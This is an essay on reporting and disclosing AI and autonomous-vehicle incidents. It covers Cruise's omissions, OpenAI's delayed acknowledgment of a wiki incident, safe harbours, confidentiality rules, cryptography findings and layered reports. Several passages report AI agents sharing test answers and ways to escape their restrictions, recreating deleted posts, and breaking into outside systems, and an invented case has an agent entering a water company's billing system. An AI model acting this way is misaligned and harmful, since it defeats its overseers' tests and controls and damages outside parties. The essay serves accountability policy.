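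Cruise's first written report to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging, although federal rules required a description of events after the crash. Several people from the legal, communications and government affairs teams had seen or edited the draft. According to Luu, they changed the wording about how the other car had thrown the pedestrian but did not discuss adding what the Cruise car did afterwards.

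A paralegal filed the second report 10 days after the crash. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates, but one of them thought the question was only about the pedestrian's medical condition and said there was no news. The paralegal then told NHTSA that nothing had changed. An employee who had set up the reporting system believed the dragging should have been in the first report, but was on holiday when Cruise filed it. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, after GM had urged the company to be more thorough.

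When many people know about an incident, each can assume that someone else has reported it. Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) notes that some employees who knew the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian did not tell colleagues who had to explain the crash to officials. Those colleagues learned about it while watching the video in a meeting. A company can reduce both problems by making one person responsible for each report and requiring that person to ask the engineers what the report is missing.

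Cruise's leaders also had reasons to avoid the subject. Early news stories had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision, and Quinn Emanuel found that the leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. The chief executive and chief operating officer also refused when the safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until the company had fixed the problem. A full account might have led regulators to order the cars off the road.

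The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This admission casts doubt on the firm's conclusion, although a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

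Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete accounts:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |

California's penalty was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024), though it might have owed her much of that even if it had been candid.

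The suspension of Cruise's California permit, three weeks after the crash, was probably much more expensive. Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled its cars. GM ended its funding in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). The missing facts don't account for all of that. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, and GM said it was withdrawing because of the time and money the business needed and the growing competition (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*).

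The penalties fit the model, because the fines were small compared with the company's other losses, but Cruise's behaviour doesn't fit it well. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the first incomplete report, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching that video. Discovery was therefore almost certain, and a company that weighed the consequences carefully would have mentioned the dragging. A larger fine might have made Cruise take more care over its reports, but it would not have led a paralegal to add information they didn't know was missing.

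Fear of personal blame can also keep employees quiet. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. That may have been fair, since regulators can't do their job if people mislead them, but an engineer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to be the person who knew about an incident. Whistleblower laws protect many employees who report their company's violations, but they do much less for those whose reports reveal their own mistakes.

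### How OpenAI classified the wiki incident

A company can also keep an incident quiet by classifying it as not reportable. A Cruise lawyer drafted an explanation along these lines, arguing that the federal report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. OpenAI explained its silence about the German wiki in a similar way.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents started posting on a wiki for software developers on 24 May 2026 and made roughly 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years. The agents were taking timed tests that required looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways of escaping their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the posts in June, the agents created backup pages.

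Visitors using OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day. This suggests someone at OpenAI discovered the activity and stopped it, though the records don't show who knew or whether they told the company's leaders. Outside researchers came across the posts in late August, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, 76 days after the first visits from its network.

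Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives OpenAI's explanation in full. The company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be discussed in publications such as the documents that accompany new models. It considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. The Hugging Face break-in affected the security of OpenAI and others, so the company handled it as a security incident and announced it the day after learning of its own involvement. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

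The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that there is a real distinction between a security incident and a research finding. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Anyone could edit the wiki, and no one has reported stolen data or a damaged business. But the moderator was spending time deleting thousands of posts, so the incident had already affected someone outside OpenAI. The moderator also couldn't have learned where the posts were coming from by reading the cases OpenAI had shared.

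There is evidence that OpenAI deliberately concealed an incident. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

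After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard might explain why OpenAI didn't disclose the incident unprompted, but it is a poor reason for not answering a direct question.

If OpenAI was weighing the risks of reporting against those of silence, it probably underestimated the chance of discovery. Around half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and the researchers could reconstruct deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history. The company may also have thought that reporting would be unusually damaging in July and August, when another embarrassing story would have added to the criticism over Hugging Face. Silence made the eventual story worse, because the story was then about secrecy as well as the agents'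 behaviour.

The harm to other people is harder to estimate. If OpenAI had published an account in late June, Hugging Face would have had about two weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents were cooperating on outside websites and trying to escape their restrictions. Hugging Face might have done nothing. But OpenAI's own leaders might have read the account. They restarted the company's hacking tests in early July without knowing how its agents had been communicating.

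As with the wiki, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into the RubyGems software registry only after others had reported it, according to NDTV. OpenAI's September reporting framework should make it harder for staff to dismiss a similar case as research, but the company still decides which cases to publish.

### Higher fines

The simplest remedy is a larger fine, though in the invented example it would have to exceed $40 million for the company to report. California's penalty for Cruise grew every day, which was a good feature, but at $7,500 a day a company would have to hide an incident for more than 14 years to reach $40 million. A fine based on a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, is more likely to matter to a large developer.

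Even a very large fine has no effect if the law doesn't require a report. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. A fine also does little if the company expects nobody to find out.

A fine for an incident can discourage a company from reporting it, because the report may be how the regulator learns of it. If the fines for having an incident and for hiding one were both $50 million, a company that reported would certainly pay $50 million, while one that stayed silent would have a good chance of paying nothing. Lawmakers therefore need to make the penalty for concealment much larger than the penalty for an incident that the company reports promptly.

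In Buie-Moltz's article, Chris Parker, who studies how companies use information, compares AI incident reporting to product recalls. Manufacturers sometimes know about defects that customers and regulators can't see. An effective system gives them a reason to reveal defects and a credible threat if they don't.

### Better detection

Unlike fines, detection can also reveal incidents that the company itself has missed. It doesn't always take much money or authority. The researchers who exposed the wiki incident worked from public pages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers quickly found more sites that agents had used after the researchers published. Regulators could pay for such searches and ask developers to label their agents' internet traffic so that website owners could trace it.

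Employees can also make discovery more likely. Suppose that each person who knows about an incident independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one will talk is about 33%, just enough to make the company in the example report. If better whistleblower protection raised each person's chance to 2%, 20 people would be enough. Real employees influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why concealment is risky when more than 100 people know.

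A company could respond to better detection by telling fewer people about incidents, keeping fewer records, or no longer looking for incidents. Telling fewer people would be dangerous because the engineers who need to stop an agent might not hear about the incident. Better detection therefore works best alongside rules that require companies to monitor their tests and preserve the logs.

### Safe harbours

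A safe harbour limits the penalties or liability of people who report promptly and candidly. In the model, this reduces what they lose by reporting. The best-known example is American aviation's confidential reporting system.

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, after its crew descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set one up in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

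A pilot who reports to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA separately finds that the pilot broke a rule. The violation must have been inadvertent. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, a lack of competence, or pilots who committed another violation in the past five years.

Many people evidently trust the system, which has received more than two million reports. That doesn't prove it prevents accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved since the 1970s. The reports also can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to send them.

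Denmark offers clearer evidence that protection can increase reporting. In 2001, it passed a law that shielded aviation staff from punishment for most mistakes they reported within 72 hours. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so both measures probably contributed to the increase.

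Aviation's reporting systems would be hard to copy exactly for AI. They mainly protect individual pilots and controllers, whereas an AI company could also want protection from lawsuits and the loss of customers. Removing names from reports, as NASA does, would also work less well. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but if a report describes hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test, readers can probably guess which of a few developers it came from. NASA's similar scheme for railways has attracted few companies, so offering confidentiality alone may not persuade companies to take part.

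MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs a site where companies can confidentially report model tampering, voice cloning and other malicious acts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A company that has lost control of its own agent might not think to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for a national database that companies could use to alert the government to incidents and new threats.

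The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect negligent companies. A developer could ignore warnings for months, let an agent break into a hospital's computer systems and then escape punishment by reporting the incident promptly. Other companies might spend less on prevention if they expected the same treatment.

Aviation reporting schemes exclude deliberate and repeated violations from protection, and an AI scheme could do the same. It could also withdraw protection if a report was misleading or the company failed to fix the fault. Victims should keep their right to compensation, because they never agreed to give it up to encourage honest reporting.

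Under these conditions, a company that isn't sure it qualifies may still keep quiet. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after receiving an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. If a regulator considered that gross negligence, OpenAI would get no protection for one of the incidents most worth reporting. A better rule might leave the company open to punishment but bar the regulator from using the report itself as evidence of fault. The regulator could still build a case from logs and interviews.

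Developers can offer a similar protection to their own employees without waiting for a new law. A company could promise not to fire employees for honest mistakes they report within a day, while still punishing those who falsify records or hide what they know. An engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet would then have a good reason to report it the same day.

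## What may be kept secret, and who oversees the secret

A company may have a good reason to leave details out of an incident report. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers through a flaw that other hospitals still have, publishing the method would help criminals attack those hospitals. But a company can make almost any embarrassing fact sound dangerous, so someone outside it should be able to see what it has withheld and judge whether the reason is good enough.

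### Six grounds for withholding details

| Ground | Whom to keep the details from | Who still needs them | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired security flaw | The public | The system's owner, the maker of the faulty product and the cyber-defence agency | Until users have had time to install a repair, often about 90 days |
| Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a toxin | The public and most officials | A few specialists who can judge the danger | As long as it could help someone cause mass harm, with a yearly review |
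| Personal data | Everyone who has no need of it | The people the data describes, and whoever must protect them | Permanently, though a company can remove names and publish the rest |
| A criminal inquiry | The suspect and the public | The regulator, and anyone who has to take precautions | Until an arrest, or a date the police have given in writing |
| Trade secrets | Competitors and the public | The regulator, and investigators who have promised confidentiality | While the secret still has commercial value |
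| Classified information | Anyone without a security clearance and a need to know | Overseers with clearances | Until the government declassifies it |

The law sets few of these periods, and the others are judgements based on common practice. None of these grounds justifies hiding that an incident happened, except in some classified cases and, briefly, during some criminal inquiries.

Keeping a detail from the public is much easier to justify than keeping it from an overseer. If a developer published the commands its agent had used to enter a server, thousands of hackers could copy them. Showing them to a few officials in confidence adds little risk, and the officials may need them to judge how weak the developer's barriers were. *High-risk AI transparency* (2025) calls this arrangement "qualified transparency". Dangerous technical knowledge is the hardest case, because a regulator's computers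 may be less secure than the developer's. In that case, officials could read the details at the developer's office without taking a copy.

### Confidentiality rules in California and the EU

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law and also restricts access inside the government. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know should see reports about a developer's internal use of its models. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither has to share them, so if Cal OES read an alarming report and did nothing, others might not find out.

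The yearly summaries that start in 2027 will go to the legislature and the governor, but they will be a weak check. CalMatters (2025) notes that readers will not learn which models were involved, because the information is anonymous. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

SB 53 has a better rule for documents that developers publish, such as their safety frameworks. Developers can redact them on similar grounds, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California could ask Cal OES to do the same in its yearly summaries, so that readers would at least know how much Cal OES had withheld and on which grounds.

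Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to keep the information they obtain confidential, including reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. It protects interests including trade secrets, public and national security, criminal proceedings and classified information, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence while regulators can disclose information only if it is "strictly necessary". The worry about easy claims is reasonable, but the Act uses "strictly necessary" to limit what officials may request, not what they may publish. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 makes confidentiality subject to the limits in the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows disclosures that EU law requires or permits. A developer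 therefore probably can't refuse to give the AI Office a transcript just because it contains trade secrets, though it can insist that the Office keep them confidential.

American securities law has a stricter time limit. The attorney general can let a listed company delay telling investors about a cybersecurity incident for up to 30 days, then add another 30 days and, in extraordinary national-security cases, 60 more. After those 120 days, only the Securities and Exchange Commission can allow a further delay. Other secrecy rules could copy this design, since a named official has to justify each extension.

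### Security flaws that someone wants to keep open

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the agreed publication date gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and withholding the details until then protects users. Google's security researchers, for example, normally allow 90 days for a fix.

Anthropic did something similar with HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The security company QNu Labs writes that in June 2026 Anthropic told the designers about a weakness. Anthropic published the weakness on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the American standards competition the next day. Publication was an easy decision because nobody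 was relying on HAWK yet.

A government that learns of a flaw may prefer to leave it open so that its spies can use it. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against the damage if someone else exploits it. If they keep it secret, they have to reconsider every year. The NSA, which wants to use many of these flaws, also administers the process as its secretariat.

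Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before hackers obtained its tool for doing so and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

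The American process was designed for flaws in products, which a manufacturer can repair, and it may not suit a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure sees a need for a formal government process to evaluate and disclose cryptographic weaknesses found with AI.

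### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with that kind of weakness in November and December 2026, after their models found problems in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. These were dangerous discoveries rather than incidents, because no AI system had harmed anyone or exceeded its limits. Two sets of findings came to light within a week and are easy to confuse.

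| | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they affect | Some newer cryptography meant to resist quantum computers | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now |
| Danger | No practical threat at the sizes in use | No immediate threat to the public, according to both companies |
| Outside review | 21 cryptographers published an assessment | The companies are working with the US government, but nobody has published an independent assessment |
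| What the public can read | Four papers | A general description, without methods or dates of discovery |

Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and also gave drafts to the US government. Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two new American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is faster than earlier methods for very large keys, but much slower for the keys people use.

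ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and one of the reviewers, as saying that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack. Britain's NCSC agreed that no realistic future computer could carry it out. Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in this family of standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in a related family.

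The two weeks of secrecy were unsuccessful. On 26 November, the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used method that the papers do not affect. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had learned of the paper in a briefing, posted its title in scrambled form. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

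The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why it had been up to "random folks like me" to reassure the public. His criticism is fair. Anthropic could have announced in mid-November that it had a theoretical result under review and that no system in use was at risk, if it was already confident of that.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American government bodies said that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use. They did not identify the methods, and they saw no immediate, widespread threat. The next day the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had protection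 designed to withstand quantum computers.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA made the request before the public rumours and wanted any such work limited to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it. The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, so its reasons are not public.

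In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in mathematics that protects the internet, and had "promptly reported" them to the government. They said they had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies announced no pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said the statement appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing.

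The companies are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check whether they reported them promptly. Outsiders also cannot tell how urgent the problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse considers Britain's 2031 target for the highest-priority services sufficient, although he wants organisations that can move sooner to do so. The companies may just be unusually cautious, or able to move faster than a bank with old computers, but a bank's security chief has to choose a date without knowing why the companies chose theirs.

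### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The best reason to keep the methods secret is that no single software update can repair a mathematical weakness. Organisations have to replace the old cryptography one system at a time. American agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to make the main changes to their most important systems, and until 2035 for most of the rest. If the companies published a practical attack now, anyone able to use it could attack every system that had not yet switched and read messages they had recorded years ago. No later repair would protect those messages.

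Even naming the affected methods would tell other AI developers which methods to target with their models. But defenders give clues whenever they protect themselves. In his timeline, thezvi notes that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a common cryptographic method. This does not establish that P-256 is affected, but attackers can watch such announcements too.

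Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The unpublished findings support her argument, since two rival companies found weaknesses separately. If American companies stopped looking, a hostile government might find the next weakness first, and defenders would get no warning.

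Her argument is stronger against a pause than against secrecy. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990, which gave the designers of one cipher time to protect it. A similar secret would probably not last as long now, with several companies using models to search for it, but even two years would let many organisations replace their most important systems.

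Openness also lets outsiders correct mistakes. The reviewers of the lattice papers could reassure the public because they had read the mathematics. They also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Publishing this would be very useful, although a complete list of the systems that had resisted attack could reveal, by elimination, which ones had not.

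The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in common cryptography could help it read other countries' messages until they replace the old methods. Its request to limit the research may be meant to prevent leaks, to control a valuable discovery, or both. The agency has urged a faster move to new cryptography, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to leave everyone exposed. But a warning that names no method may still leave foreign targets unsure what to replace first.

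On balance, it seems right to withhold the methods until the most important systems have switched. Withholding the dates of discovery is harder to justify. The dates might reveal which generation of model can find such weaknesses, but the companies could at least give them to an overseer outside the NSA.

Most accidents do not need such long secrecy. When an agent enters a company's server through an ordinary software flaw, the software's maker can often repair it within weeks, and the developer can publish most of the story before the repair is finished. But a developer has more reason to hide an accident than a discovery, because an accident suggests carelessness while a discovery can bring prestige. The cryptography episode suggests that, for accidents too, a company should have a short public statement ready from the day it shares a secret with outsiders, because the secret may leak.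 Any reassurance should also specify which finding it covers, since "no practical threat" was true of the lattice papers but did not rule out problems elsewhere.

### Who can check a secret

Reviewers with security clearances can examine the evidence itself. In the cryptography case, a few mathematicians from outside the NSA and the companies could check how serious the weaknesses were and whether the migration dates made sense. They might be hard to find, because many cryptographers with clearances have worked for an intelligence agency. The company under review should not choose them, and they should be free to publish a one-page conclusion even if the rest of their review stays classified.

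Legislative committees have more authority. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Hours before the lattice papers came out, two Democratic members asked the committee's Republican chairman for another classified briefing, with both companies and several agencies. The committee has scheduled an open hearing for 10 December, but the four witnesses listed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* include nobody from either company or the NSA. An open hearing can examine the country's preparedness but can't check the secret findings.

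Members of Congress without a committee's backing can do little more than ask for information. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues requested details of the summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent some information, but neither met the standard of transparency the members had requested, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Johnson reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) that House Democrats have signalled that they plan to investigate AI companies. They will control the committees from January and can then issue subpoenas.

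Politicians may also repeat what they hear. In June, Senator Mark Warner said publicly that the head of the NSA had told him in a private briefing that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that people online then distorted this into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Warner was making a reasonable argument for testing models sooner, and the public learned something important. But an agency that expects its briefings to become public may start leaving things out of them.

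The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency's spies had used the companies' findings while officials were asking the companies to keep quiet. But inspectors general cannot order an agency to publish, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once in January 2025. Britain has a more independent check on a similar decision. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, reviews how the intelligence agency GCHQ decides whether to disclose security flaws.

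Automatic publication dates are useful because these overseers can do little about a secret they have never heard of. In 2024, about 40 researchers at an event run by the US standards agency NIST found 139 ways to get round the safeguards of AI systems. NIST never published the resulting report. People familiar with the matter said this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. If the report had carried a publication date, someone would have had to give a reason for missing it, and political embarrassment is not one of the six grounds.

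American officials who classify information have to set a date for releasing it, but the usual default of ten years is far too long for most AI incidents. A default of 90 days would suit most accidents, and a year might suit a weakness in cryptography. A company or agency that wants more time should have to persuade someone else to extend the date. Reviewers with security clearances could make that decision, and a committee of legislators could receive a list of every extension.

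### One incident at three levels of detail

A developer can satisfy most of these overseers by writing layered reports, in which each reader gets as much detail as they need. In this invented case, an agent enters a water company's billing system through an unknown flaw in a remote-access program. The developer publishes this notice on 12 March 2027:

> On 9 March, an AI agent that we were testing entered a water company's billing system without permission and opened 212 customers' records. It did not reach the equipment that treats or pumps water. One of our engineers had switched off a filter that should have stopped it. We ended the test and told the company the same day. We are not naming the company or the program the agent exploited, because users have not yet repaired the flaw. We will name the program by 10 June or explain why we cannot.

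The regulator receives a confidential report the same day:

> The agent ran on version 4.1 of our unreleased model. At 02:10 UTC on 9 March, it used a previously unknown flaw in ExampleConnect to enter Example Water's billing server. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 02:40, but nobody read it until 05:30, and we stopped the test at 05:35. An engineer had switched off the network filter on 2 March to make the test run faster. The maker of ExampleConnect expects to release a fix by 2 April. On 11 March, the national cyber agency asked us not to name the program before 10 June. Its reasons are classified, but the cleared reviewers can see them.

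The cleared reviewers receive both of those accounts and a further note over a secure channel:

> We have attached the agent's full transcript, including the commands that exploit the flaw. You can run the model at our office. The cyber agency believes that a foreign intelligence service has used the same flaw since January, and it will show you the evidence. Please tell the regulator whether this justifies waiting until 10 June, and whether our other two accounts leave out anything important.

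The public notice includes the switched-off filter because none of the six grounds for secrecy covers it, even though it is embarrassing. All three accounts omit the customers' names, since the water company already has them and can warn its customers itself. The reviewers may well question the date, because the maker expects to release a repair ten weeks earlier. If they think users could install the repair by the end of April, the regulator can ask the cyber agency to justify the remaining six weeks.
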